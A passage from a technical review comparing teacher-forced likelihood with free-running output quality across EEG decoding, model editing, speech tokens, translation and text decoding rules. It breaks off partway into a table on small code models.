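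The researchers still argue that decoding is feasible and blame the older datasets, in which nobody reads the same sentence twice on different days. They recorded two volunteers who silently recalled each sentence up to 16 times. A model then mapped each recording to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a sentence, and they measured how well this embedding correlated with that of the true sentence. The best model reached 17%, against 6.5% for noise. This is reasonable evidence of a weak signal, but not of text decoding, because the test involves no generated text. On the same recordings, free-running BLEU-1 was 16.2 for EEG and 16.0 for noise. In their experiment on the effect of more data, the test recordings were further repetitions of training sentences, and adding other sentences brought no gain. They estimate that a model would need about 700 repetitions of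 each sentence to approach the quality of machine translation.

### Facts edited into a model

Model editing changes a language model's parameters to insert or correct a single fact without full retraining. Researchers had reported success rates close to 100%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six editing methods on questions the models had originally answered wrongly. The success rate averaged about 96% under the customary scoring, while a realistic test gave 38.5% for Llama 2 7B.

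The usual scoring differs from the realistic test in four ways. It omits task instructions, supplies the correct prefix, cuts the output to the length of the correct answer, and gives credit for each matching token. Yang and colleagues changed these one at a time on Llama 3 8B with 3,000 questions. The results below are averaged over five editing methods.

| Scoring | Question alone | Question with task instructions |
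|---|---|---|
| Teacher-forced, share of matching tokens | 97% | 80% |
| Free-running, cut to the correct length, share of matching tokens | 93% | 61% |
| Same output, judged right or wrong by GPT-4o mini | 91% | 54% |
| Free-running until the model stops, judged right or wrong | 30% | 34% |

When the prompt is the question alone, the correct prefix adds only 4 points, and almost all of the collapse comes from letting the model decide where to stop. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. Teacher forcing hides this failure too, because a scorer who feeds in the reference also decides where the answer ends. With instructions in the prompt, the correct prefix adds 19 points, about as much as the stopping rule. The loss is largest for the weakest methods. GRACE fell from 41% to 4%, while ROME fell only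 from 93% to 85%. The abstract's emphasis on teacher forcing is therefore fair for prompts that differ from the one used in editing, but misleading for the bare question.

Answers in these datasets are only a few tokens long, so errors have little room to compound, and leakage is the more likely cause of the 19 points. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, measured leakage directly in an unedited model. They asked Llama 3 8B Instruct 2,000 factual questions from a standard dataset and had another model judge whether Llama's own answers agreed with the reference.

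| | Questions it answered correctly (33%) | Questions it answered wrongly (67%) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher-forced token accuracy | 40.6% | 37.6% |
| Exact match of the whole answer | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Knowing the fact adds only 3 points to the teacher-forced score, so most of the 37.6% must come from words that are easy to predict from the words before them, whatever the question. Exact match is no better as a test of knowledge. The model knew the answers in the left-hand column but matched the reference string only once in 200 questions, because "MIT" counts as wrong when the reference spells out the name. Over all the questions, the teacher-forced score was about 38% and the exact-match score about 0.2%, and neither is close to the 33% that the model got right.

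Researchers use these scores to check edit locality, meaning whether an edit leaves unrelated knowledge unchanged. After 2,000 edits with AdaEdit, teacher-forced accuracy on unrelated questions rose from 38.6% to 48.0%, yet the model's most likely first token after the question stayed the same only 14% of the time. The edits probably taught the model the dataset's short answer format, which would raise the score whether or not the old knowledge survived. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the model's predictions at the end of the question before and after the edit. The prefix contains no part of the answer at that point, so it can't leak any of it, but the comparison misses damage that appears later in the answer.

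### Exact recall

Leakage matters less when the task is to reproduce a long string that the model has already seen. *ROTE* (Chen, Güttel and Mozaffari, 2026) builds such a test by repeating random strings of letters until they reach 3,500 symbols. A model learns to predict each symbol from the previous 100, which always determine it. It then generates the last 100 symbols greedily. These symbols were not in the training data, but they repeat the same pattern. Across 640 training runs, the share of error-free continuations ranged from 57.5% to 92.5%, depending on the architecture.

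In a smaller comparison, they gave six architectures about the same number of parameters and trained each eight times on the most complex strings.

| Architecture | Teacher-forced loss | Exact continuations | Average edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 0.031 | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| Performer | 0.036 | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| RWKV | 0.039 | 5 of 8 | 0.134 |
| Transformer | 0.040 | 7 of 8 | 0.005 |
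| GRU | 0.047 | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| LSTM | 0.056 | 8 of 8 | 0 |

Edit distance here is the share of symbols that need changing to repair the string. The LSTM, an older recurrent network, has the worst loss but never makes a mistake, while RWKV has a lower loss and fails three times in eight. A model's loss rises when it gives the correct symbols less probability, but its greedy output stays correct as long as those symbols remain the most likely. The ranking is weak evidence, though, because training stopped once the loss reached about 0.05, which bunched the losses together, and eight runs on four strings are too few to distinguish a loss of 0.039 from one of 0.040.

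The strict metric explains much of the contrast between good predictions and failed continuations. Strings at this complexity typically ran for 174 symbols before repeating. A model that gets one symbol wrong per cycle is 99.4% accurate under teacher forcing, but a 100-symbol continuation would include that error 57% of the time.

Edit distance can reveal error feedback, which the exact score cannot. The Transformer's single failure had a distance of about 0.04, or four symbols in a hundred, while RWKV's three failures averaged about 0.36. Under teacher forcing, a wrong choice adds at least 0.69 nats to the loss, because the right symbol then has at most half the probability. Even if all of RWKV's loss had come from those three runs, they could have been wrong on at most 15% of symbols when given correct prefixes. They were wrong on at least 36% when they continued from their own output,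 so for this architecture mistakes led to more mistakes.

*Progressive Cramming* (2026) trains an embedding from which a language model should reproduce a given text, and continues until the model picks every token correctly under teacher forcing. Greedy decoding should then reproduce the text exactly, but it sometimes diverges. Teacher forcing processes the whole text in one pass, while generation processes one growing prefix at a time, so the hardware adds the same numbers in a different order. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks, and an early change makes much of the later text wrong. Generating with passes of constant length restored most of the lost tokens, while higher numerical precision did not. The initial mistake is trivial here, so nearly all the lost text is due to error feedback.

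### Speech

Many speech systems also predict tokens, which are code numbers produced by a codec, a program that compresses audio. Della Libera, Subakan and Ravanelli (2025), in *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens*, trained models to convert a noisy recording into the tokens of a clean one. They transcribed the output with a speech recogniser and counted the words that differed from a transcript of the clean recording. Their autoregressive models predict each clean token from the noisy recording and the clean tokens before it. For comparison, they also trained models that use only the noisy recording.

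| Tokens | No prefix at all | Teacher-forced | Free-running | Free-running after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec (acoustic) | 30.2% | 18.3% | 37.5% | 24.0% |
| DAC (acoustic) | 31.2% | 27.3% | 56.0% | 31.7% |
| WavLM (semantic) | 22.4% | 20.8% | 27.7% | 22.8% |

The models without a prefix are a useful control because neither leakage nor their own earlier errors can affect their output. Leakage might explain why teacher forcing beats them, but it cannot explain why the free-running models do worse than the models without a prefix. That shortfall is 7 points for EnCodec, 25 for DAC and 5 for WavLM. It measures error feedback only roughly, because the architectures differ slightly. The free-running speech sounded about as clean as the teacher-forced speech, with automatic quality scores of 3.38 and 3.39 for DAC, but it contained the wrong words.

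Acoustic tokens are designed to preserve everything about the sound, including the speaker's voice, and one token per time step is not enough. EnCodec and DAC used four codebooks here, each with 1,024 possible codes. Each codebook after the first encodes what the previous ones left out. The model predicts all four codes at once and feeds them back in. If each code is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all four are right only 81% of the time. After ten steps, the chance of at least one wrong code in the prefix is 87%, compared with 40% for a single codebook. WavLM's semantic tokens use one code per step and mainly keep the linguistic content. The number of codebooks cannot be the whole explanation, because EnCodec and DAC have the same number and very different gaps.

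The extra training in the last column switched off teacher forcing for the final five epochs (passes through the data) and removed most of the damage. Each clean token in this task corresponds to one noisy input token, so the right target at each step stays the same whatever the model wrote before. The old objection to scheduled sampling, that the target ignores what the model has already written, therefore does not apply.

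In text-to-speech, nothing fixes the timing in this way. In *Bridging the Gap Between Training and Inference in LM-Based TTS Models*, Zhang, Mu and colleagues (2025) plotted how often the model's token matches the reference token at the same position. Accuracy was clearly higher under teacher forcing than in free-running generation, but it was low in both because similar sounds can have different tokens. The curves are poor evidence of error feedback. Zhang and colleagues observe that these models tend to speed up in long utterances, and once the speech has shifted by one position, later tokens can count as wrong even if the speech sounds good.

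Their word error rates are more informative. Mixing the model's own tokens into training lowered the rate for CosyVoice 2, a published speech model, from 6.23% to 4.21% on LibriSpeech, a set of recorded readings. On a set of utterances shorter than ten seconds, it fell only from 4.83% to 4.64%. A second model showed the same pattern. Speech takes 50 to 100 tokens per second, so errors can build up over thousands of tokens in a long utterance. But the models had trained on LibriSpeech, so familiarity may account for part of the larger gain there.

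### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

The amount of harm to the same model can also vary with the input. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German-to-English system on medical text and tested it on medical text, software manuals, law, the Koran and film subtitles. Human judges looked for hallucinations, meaning fluent translations unrelated to the source. For example, the system translated a line from the Koran about not listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines." The judges found hallucinations in 1% to 2% of the medical translations and 33% to 35% of the others.

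Wang and Sennrich fed the system two kinds of English sentence, correct translations and random medical sentences of the same length, and recorded the probability of each token. They did not score the translations both with and without the correct prefix. On unfamiliar text, the correct translation had a clear advantage only for the first few tokens. After that, the system gave the random sentence about as much probability as the right one, since it was predicting each word mainly from the English words before it. A wrong opening therefore barely lowered the probability of the words that followed. Much the same happens with the EEG models that begin with "He was" and continue with a plausible biography. On medical text, the correct opening had such a large advantage that the system rarely began to hallucinate.

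They then trained the system further with minimum risk training, which samples several of the system's own translations and lowers their average error. Hallucinations fell from 35% to 29% in one version of the system and from 33% to 26% in another. BLEU on unfamiliar text rose by 0.5 and 0.8 points but did not improve consistently on medical text. This is evidence that exposure bias plays a role, but the method also replaces likelihood with a translation score, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that change from the effect of training on the system's own translations.

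Across these tasks, the gap between scores with and without the correct prefix is largest for EEG, where the prefix supplies nearly all the usable information and the input almost none. It is also large for acoustic speech tokens, where most of the loss comes from the model conditioning on its own errors, and for edited facts when the prompt is reworded. The gap is much smaller for semantic speech tokens and for edited facts tested with the prompt used in the edit. For open-ended text, He and colleagues' swap ratios indicate a loss of a few per cent at most. Any new paired result needs a control, such as noise in place of the input or a model with no prefix, because the two scores alone cannot show whether the free-running model deteriorated or the correct prefix helped the teacher-forced one.

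## The same model under different decoding rules

Changing the decoding rule does not change a model's parameters or its held-out NLL, so any difference in the output comes from how the program picks tokens. Arora and colleagues found that excess error ranged from 25% to 70% when only the rule varied. The text can change from a readable article to one sentence repeated until the length limit.

### GPT-2 under eight rules

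Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, worked with GPT-2 Large, a model of about 770 million parameters. They gave it the openings of web documents from outside its training data, up to 40 tokens each, and let it continue for up to 200. They collected 5,000 passages and compared decoding rules on three measures:

- Perplexity is GPT-2's own perplexity on the finished text.
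- A passage ends in a loop if a phrase of at least two tokens occurs three or more times in a row at its end.
- HUSE is the combined score of Hashimoto and colleagues, from 0 to 1. It is high when a classifier that sees both human ratings and the model's probabilities can't tell the text from human writing.

| Text | Perplexity | Ends in a loop | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% | – |
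| Greedy choice | 1.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Beam search, 16 sequences | 1.48 | 28.94% | – |
| Ancestral sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% | 0.08 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

The 12.38 in the first row is the ordinary teacher-forced score, and it applies to every row below because all the rows use the same model. Greedy decoding gets stuck in a loop in nearly three out of four passages, while nucleus sampling loops about as rarely as human writers do. Given a news story about English-speaking unicorns, beam search repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over, and ancestral sampling wrote about cattle who say "Lunch, marge."

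Once GPT-2 starts repeating a phrase, it tends to continue, because the probability it gives the phrase rises with each repetition. Holtzman and colleagues saw this rise for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones. The figure for beam search makes it look somewhat better than it is, because wider beams also produce shorter texts. With a beam width of 64 or more, GPT-2 tends to stop immediately after the prompt.

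For HUSE, 20 annotators rated how typical each text was, with 200 texts per decoding rule. These ratings are only half of the score, which also depends on the model's probabilities. Top-k sampling with k = 40 scores far below ancestral sampling partly because its text is too predictable, which the classifier can detect from the probabilities.

### Nucleus sampling on five tokens

Holtzman and colleagues blame the gibberish produced by ancestral sampling on the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that each have little probability but together have too much. They introduced nucleus sampling, which cuts off the tail at a point that depends on the context. At each step, it samples only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold p, such as 0.9.

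| Token | Model's probability | Running total | After trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.474 |
| at | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.316 |
| late | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.126 |
| for | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.084 |
| early | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0 |

1. The program sorts the tokens from most to least probable.
2. It adds up their probabilities until the total reaches 0.9. After "late" the total is only 0.87, so "for" stays in as well.
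3. It drops everything after that point, here only "early".
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by 0.95 so that they sum to 1 again, and draws one token.

If "the" had a probability of 0.93, the nucleus would contain only that word, and nucleus sampling would act like greedy decoding. After a prefix that many words could follow, the nucleus might contain a thousand tokens. Top-k keeps the same number of tokens in both cases. A temperature of 0.7 would lower the probability of "early" to about 2% but not to zero.

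*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason why trimming helps. It proves that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn has a nonzero true probability.

With this rule the model can no longer generate "The ferry left early", although a person wrote it. The same problem affected HUSE. Trimmed rules at first scored close to 0, even though people liked their text, so Holtzman and colleagues mixed in the untrimmed distribution with a weight of 10%. The 0.97 is therefore the score for a slightly modified version of nucleus sampling.

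### The likelihood trap

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) had GPT-2 Large continue 48 prompts of 20 words each with exactly 30 tokens, using 20 combinations of decoding rule and setting. They measured quality with more than 38,000 paired ratings from crowdworkers and variety with the entropy of the output. Ancestral sampling had the most variety and the lowest ratings. The other rules were rated about equally when variety was high. When it was low, nucleus sampling was rated highest, followed by top-k and then temperature. Raters agreed with one another only weakly, so small differences between rules mean little, but a second group of raters also strongly disliked ancestral sampling.

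Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the probability a model gives to its own output tracks the output's quality. They had 146 crowdworkers rate 100 continuations spread over the whole range of likelihoods. Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell, a drop they call the likelihood trap. A log-probability of −58 over 30 tokens is a loss of 1.9 nats per token, or a perplexity of about 7. For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons football team, a sensible continuation had a log-probability of −74, and one that mostly repeated the prompt had −14. The turning point is a rough estimate because it comes from 20 averages of five texts each, and it probably differs between prompts.

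Raters scored a decoder designed around this finding below every other rule. It drew complete texts by ancestral sampling, rejected any that were likelier than the turning point, and favoured the likelier ones among the rest. Zhang and colleagues also paired texts that had the same total probability, one from ancestral sampling and one from sampling at temperature 0.7, and raters clearly preferred the second. So two outputs can have equal likelihood under the same model and still differ in quality.

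### The most probable translation

Translation should suit maximisation better than storytelling does, because the source sentence limits what a good output can be. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found the most probable translation of each of 2,169 sentences under an English-to-German transformer. Adding a token cannot raise the probability of a sequence, so their search can drop any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far.

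| Search | BLEU | Sentences where it misses the most probable output | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 sequences | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The most probable translation was an empty string for 51.8% of the sentences. The share was 25.8% for a stronger transformer and close to 100% for source sentences longer than 40 tokens.

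If a good translation has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 60%, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.00004. An empty output with a probability of 0.0001 is more probable, even though the model would almost never produce one by sampling. Forbidding empty outputs didn't solve the problem, because exact search then tended to return translations less than half as long as the source. When Stahlberg and Byrne fixed the output length to match the human reference, exact search scored 37.9 against 37.0 for beam search, on the half of the test set where they could run it.

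### Why probability and quality part at the top

A biased coin shows the same effect without any model error. If heads comes up 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. It is 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails, but it almost never occurs. Sequences with 60 heads are far more common as a group because there are about 10²⁸ of them. Good texts resemble these mixed sequences, since each one is improbable but the group is common.

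Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, add that a trace of bad training data can make a bad text the most probable output. Suppose a scientific paper has 2^100 equally good abstracts, but a small fraction of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead. A bad output becomes the most probable one once that fraction exceeds about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. If one example in a trillion is bad, a perfectly trained model gives a bad output the highest probability, even though ancestral sampling would produce a bad output only once in a trillion attempts. For a short sentence with 20 equally good translations and ten bad ones, the fraction would have to exceed a third.

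Other kinds of noise harm sampling but not maximisation. If every word of a 100-word story has an independent 10% chance of being misspelled, sampled stories contain ten mistakes on average and only about one in 38,000 has none, but the most probable story has no mistakes. No single decoding rule is therefore safe against both kinds of noise.

Yoshida and colleagues used exact search to find LLaMA-7B's most probable response to each of 1,000 instructions. The response was empty for 70.7% of them. The share was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of the model fine-tuned on complete answers. Most prompts with empty top responses were open-ended, while prompts with a single factual answer tended to get a non-empty response. In a translation model, the most probable output of a given length, up to 12 tokens, was nearly always fluent if that length allowed a full sentence.

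Holtzman and colleagues conjecture a further reason. They suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so human writing keeps departing from the most predictable word, and a model trained to predict one word at a time will assign such writing a low probability.

### Whether the search is to blame

In translation, using exact search to find the model's most probable output gave far worse results than beam search. Beam search's failure to find good sentences with high probability therefore can't explain the model's poor output. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that a standard translation system needs "just the right amount of beam search errors". In open-ended writing, human text has much lower probability per token than beam-search text, so a better search would produce text even less like human writing.

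A stronger defence of likelihood is that maximisation is the wrong way to use a good model, and the coin and the abstracts support that. But this implies that output quality depends on the decoding rule, which NLL does not take into account. The defence also doesn't apply to ancestral sampling, which involves no search. A perfect model sampled this way would write text as predictable as human text. GPT-2's perplexity is 12.38 on human text and 22.73 on its own samples, so the problem there is in the model itself.

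Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, studied this fault in longer texts. They had four models continue real passages by ancestral sampling and measured how uncertain each model's prediction of the next word was at every step, averaged over more than 500 continuations. This uncertainty rose steeply. If a model's distribution matched the language, the uncertainty would stay level and equal the model's loss on real text. The table gives the loss and the uncertainty as perplexities, using the uncertainty after 700 words as an estimate of its long-run value.

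| Model | On real text | On its own text |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| LSTM, Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer, Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2 | 23.7 | 61.2 |

OpenAI had not released GPT-2's validation data, so for that row they used *New York Times* articles.

By this measure, the models are well calibrated after real prefixes, where their uncertainty roughly matches their loss. They are poorly calibrated after prefixes they generated themselves, which the test score does not evaluate. Braverman and colleagues' worst case is essentially the junk-token model described earlier.

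Their exact remedy raises the probability of every complete text to some power and rescales, choosing the power that gives real text the lowest NLL. They prove that the two quantities then agree and that the NLL on real text does not get worse. Nobody can compute this, because it requires a sum over all possible texts. A more practical version adjusts each token's probability according to how uncertain the model would be after it, and it lowered one LSTM's perplexity on its own long texts by almost 20 points. But matching this one quantity doesn't make text good, because a model that picks each word independently also shows no drift, and it would pass He and colleagues' swap test too.

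### Newer models and post-training

Greedy decoding remains common. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, notes that Google's Gemini report used it. Greedy decoding also harms the output of newer models less than it harmed GPT-2's. *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (2024) found that post-trained models, which are fine-tuned on instructions and preferences after pretraining, repeat themselves much less under greedy decoding than models that are only pretrained. It suggests this is because instruction data contain little repetition.

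Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, define a model's branching factor as the exponential of its average uncertainty over its own output, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens. They found that post-training reduced it by a factor of two to five overall, and by as much as ten at the start of a response, where it fell from 12 to 1.2. The decoding rule then has fewer plausible tokens to choose between, and the effect shows in their accuracy figures on multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, where the models reasoned before answering.

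| Model | Temperature 0.6, p = 0.9 | Ancestral sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, pretrained only | 78.0% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 78.5% | 75.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 54.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.0% | 50.5% |

The pretrained 70B model loses 14.5 points when the decoding rule changes, but its NLL stays the same. It is level with its post-trained version under one rule and 12 points behind under the other. Aligned models are less sensitive to decoding here, as the abstract states, but the smaller Instruct model still loses a fifth of its accuracy.

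How post-training narrows the distribution is less clear. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for most of the drop in branching factor in one 7B model, while preference training accounted for most of it in a 13B model from the same family. When Yang and colleagues let a small post-trained model supply single words where a large pretrained model was unsure, the large model's branching factor soon fell. They interpret this to mean that post-training mainly steers the model into narrow paths it already contained. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) also reports a smaller spread between sampled answers after preference training on several tasks.

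Their results on length conflict with Braverman and colleagues'. In Llama 2 and Llama 3, the branching factor usually fell as the text went on, with or without post-training. But they trimmed the distribution at p = 0.9 before measuring, which removes the tail that Holtzman and colleagues blame for incoherent samples. Their models are also much stronger. Either difference could explain the conflict.

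Repetition has returned in reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave several open models problems from a school mathematics contest and counted a response as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, a 1.5B model looped in 30% of responses, compared with 4% for the 32B model it was distilled from. Raising the temperature removed most of the loops. Several ordinary instruction-tuned models had few to begin with.

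Pipis and colleagues trace part of the problem to maximum likelihood itself. Suppose the training text takes the right next step 70% of the time and goes back to the start 30% of the time. A model that cannot tell the right step from four wrong ones minimizes NLL by giving each of the five 14% and going back 30%. Greedy decoding then always goes back. A transformer trained on a similar maze-like task found the goal in 5.5% of greedy attempts, when guessing would succeed in 20%. Sampling gets the model out of the loop but does not correct the probabilities that led into it. After training on walks that also explored wrong branches, the model reached the goal in 72% of attempts at temperature 1, but needed 67 steps on average where a perfect learner would need 25.

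In *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), one model fell into loops in 26.6% of its greedy outputs and 5.9% of its sampled ones. Replacing two tokens where the loop began cut these rates to 10.8% and 0.7%, so most loops depend on a few early token choices.

Commercial systems also get stuck in loops. *LZ Penalty* (2025) documents a runaway repetition by Gemini 2.5 Pro in a coding tool but calls such cases uncommon. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) wrote 700 tasks designed to provoke loops, such as long division to many digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, leading models of 2025, looped on 5% to 7% of these tasks at default settings, and on none of the questions from two standard benchmarks. Open reasoning models looped on 15% to 62% of the tasks. Post-training did not consistently reduce looping on these tasks. Google's Gemma 2 27B looped on 16% of them before instruction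 tuning and 25% after.

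## Whether better likelihood goes with better output across models

Developers mostly use likelihood to choose between models, so the useful experiment is to compare different models under the same decoding rule. Researchers who did this found correlations between likelihood and output quality that range from nearly perfect to strongly negative, depending mostly on which models they compared.

### Three families of translation model

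Lee, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Discrepancy between Density Estimation and Sequence Generation*, trained translation models on five language pairs. They compared each model's likelihood on human reference translations with the BLEU score of the translations it produced. The models came from three families:

- Autoregressive models are ordinary transformers that write one token after another.
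- Latent-variable models with a Gaussian prior first choose a list of hidden numbers for each position in the output, then predict all the words at once from those numbers and the source sentence. The prior is the distribution of the hidden numbers given the source, here a separate bell curve for each number.
- Latent-variable models with a flow prior work the same way, but a normalising flow, which is a chain of invertible functions, reshapes the bell curves into a more complicated distribution. Hidden numbers at different positions can then depend on one another.

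Predicting all the words at once makes the second family about six times as fast as a transformer. The table gives the English-to-German results, with the log-likelihoods converted to losses. The models in the last two columns were trained on a transformer's translations instead of human ones, a form of distillation.

| Model | Loss | BLEU | Loss, distilled | BLEU, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
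| Transformer, small | 1.77 | 24.5 | 2.36 | 24.9 |
| Transformer, base | 1.44 | 28.2 | 2.19 | 27.9 |
| Transformer, large | 1.35 | 29.4 | 2.13 | 28.3 |
| Gaussian prior, base | 1.51 | 15.7 | 2.44 | 24.5 |
| Gaussian prior, large | 1.47 | 17.3 | 2.24 | 25.5 |
| Flow prior, small | 1.41 | 18.2 | 2.13 | 22.0 |
| Flow prior, base | 1.23 | 18.6 | 2.05 | 21.8 |

Among models trained on human data, the one with the higher log-likelihood translates better within every family. Across all seven models, however, the correlation between log-likelihood and BLEU is −0.08. It rises to 0.93 if we subtract each family's average from its members' scores. The base flow model had the best likelihood on all five language pairs, but a transformer always had the best BLEU.

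Lee and colleagues describe the agreement between likelihood and output quality among transformers as perfect, but they compared few models. They trained three sizes for two of the language pairs, two sizes for another two, and only one for the fifth.

The flow model's lead in likelihood is also uncertain. Lee and colleagues gave the latent-variable models the length of the reference when computing its likelihood, whereas a transformer has to predict where the sentence ends. If ten lengths were equally plausible, predicting the length would add 2.3 nats to the loss, or 0.09 per token for a 25-token sentence. The losses look like per-token averages, so this would account for most of the flow model's lead of 0.12 over the large transformer. But they estimated the latent-variable likelihoods by sampling, which tends to make them slightly too low. Neither correction would explain why models with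 similar likelihoods differ by 11 BLEU points.

The abstract also states that the flow prior gives worse translations than the Gaussian one. That holds for four of the five pairs after distillation, but with the original data, the base flow model had a higher BLEU than the base Gaussian model on four of the five.

Decoding may explain part of the gap between the families. The transformers used beam search, while the latent-variable models started from a typical value of the hidden numbers and refined the translation in one or more rounds. After distillation, one round of refinement raised the base Gaussian model from 23.2 to 24.5 but the base flow model only from 21.6 to 21.8. Lee and colleagues suspect that good outputs are harder to find in latent-variable models, so the flow model may give high probability to good translations that its decoding procedure doesn't reach.

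Distillation raised the Gaussian models' BLEU by more than 8 points while their loss on human translations got much worse. It also reversed the correlation between log-likelihood and BLEU across the checkpoints of a single model. For base models trained on human translations, the correlation was 0.93 for the transformer, 0.83 for the Gaussian model and 0.68 for the flow model. For the distilled versions, it was −0.76, −0.90 and −0.87. A plausible reason is that a distilled model learns its teacher's narrower wording, so it gives human wording less and less probability while its own translations improve. Even among models with the same architecture, then, likelihood is a useful guide only if the test text resembles what the models learned to imitate.

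The gap between model families persisted on unfamiliar text. Among models trained on transcribed talks and tested on news, the base flow model had a lower loss than the small transformer (2.62 against 2.79) but a worse BLEU score (12.6 against 18.5). Lee and colleagues report the same pattern for models trained on news and tested on talks, but the transformers' figures in that table nearly match those for the original test set, which suggests a copying error.

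### Perplexity and a chatbot's replies

The best-known result in favour of likelihood comes from Google's chatbot Meena. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained many versions of Meena on the same 40 billion words of social media conversations, varying the number of layers and attention heads, the length of training and the type of transformer. Some versions learned from another model's probabilities instead of the real next tokens.

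Crowdworkers then held 100 conversations with each version, on any subject they liked, and judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The score, SSA, is the average of the two percentages. Specificity matters because a bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70% of the time, but its SSA was only 35%.

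Perplexity explained 93% of the variance in SSA, a correlation of about −0.96. On a fixed set of 1,477 conversation openings, it explained 94%. The best version had a perplexity of 10.2 and an SSA of 72%, compared with 86% for people talking to each other. Repeated evaluations of that version varied by only 1 or 2 points, so noisy ratings don't explain the relation. Adiwardana and colleagues say it is unclear whether the relation would hold at lower perplexities.

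This is strong evidence that a lower NLL goes with better free-running replies, but only under narrow conditions. All the versions belonged to one family, learned next-token prediction from the same conversations, and used the same decoding rule, which drew 20 replies at a temperature of 0.88 and kept the most probable.

SSA also depended on the decoding rule. Drawing one reply instead of 20 lowered SSA by about 10 points. Top-k sampling with k = 40 at temperature 1 raised the best version's SSA from 72% to 74%, and a filter against replies that repeat earlier ones raised it to 79%. Without the filter, about a third of the conversations had such repetitions towards the end. With beam search, a version with the same perplexity answered the question "Why do you like the ocean?" with "I don't like the ocean. I love it."

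### Why likelihood works within a family

Suppose a model's quality equals an amount shared by its whole family, minus a positive constant times its loss, plus some noise. When we compare two models from one family, the shared amount cancels, so the model with the lower loss is better unless the noise outweighs the difference in loss. When we compare models from different families, the two shared amounts remain, and we can't infer them from the loss.

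In the English-to-German figures, one extra nat of loss goes with a BLEU score about 10 points lower among models of the same family. At equal loss, the transformers score about 11 points higher than the flow models. A flow model would therefore need a loss more than one nat lower to match a transformer's BLEU score, but the seven losses in the table differ by at most 0.54 nats.

The shared amount includes every strength or weakness that comes from what the members have in common, such as the training objective, the source of the training text and the decoding procedure. If all versions of a chatbot put a little too much probability on implausible words and the same decoding rule trims the excess from all of them, the defect barely affects their ranking. It matters again when one of them is compared with a model that is decoded differently, or with one trained by a method such as GOLD, which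 improves precision but worsens perplexity. Some parts of the loss cancel in the same way. The entropy of the test text cancels in every comparison, but the advantage of knowing the true length cancels only between latent-variable models.

A high correlation also requires a wide range of losses. Suppose the constant is 10 BLEU points per nat and noise moves each score by about 0.5 points. If the models' losses have a standard deviation of 0.2 nats, the correlation between loss and BLEU is −0.97. If the standard deviation is 0.02 nats, the correlation is only −0.37, although the underlying relation is the same. A near-perfect correlation over models of very different sizes is therefore weak evidence that likelihood can be used to choose between two models with similar losses.

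### Models that train for too long

The relation can also fail within one model as it trains. In *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation*, Sirivella, Newaz and Melo (2026) tracked loss and generated code over 40 passes through about 38,000 short Python examples. Their recursive model runs the same two layers ten times, so it has the depth of a 20-layer transformer but roughly the parameters of a 2-layer one. They compared it with ordinary transformers of both depths, training each model three times from different random seeds.

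At nine points in training, each model wrote five programs for each of 50 held-out prompts. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded the programs from 0 to 10.

| Model | Passes over the data | Validation loss | Test perplexity | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
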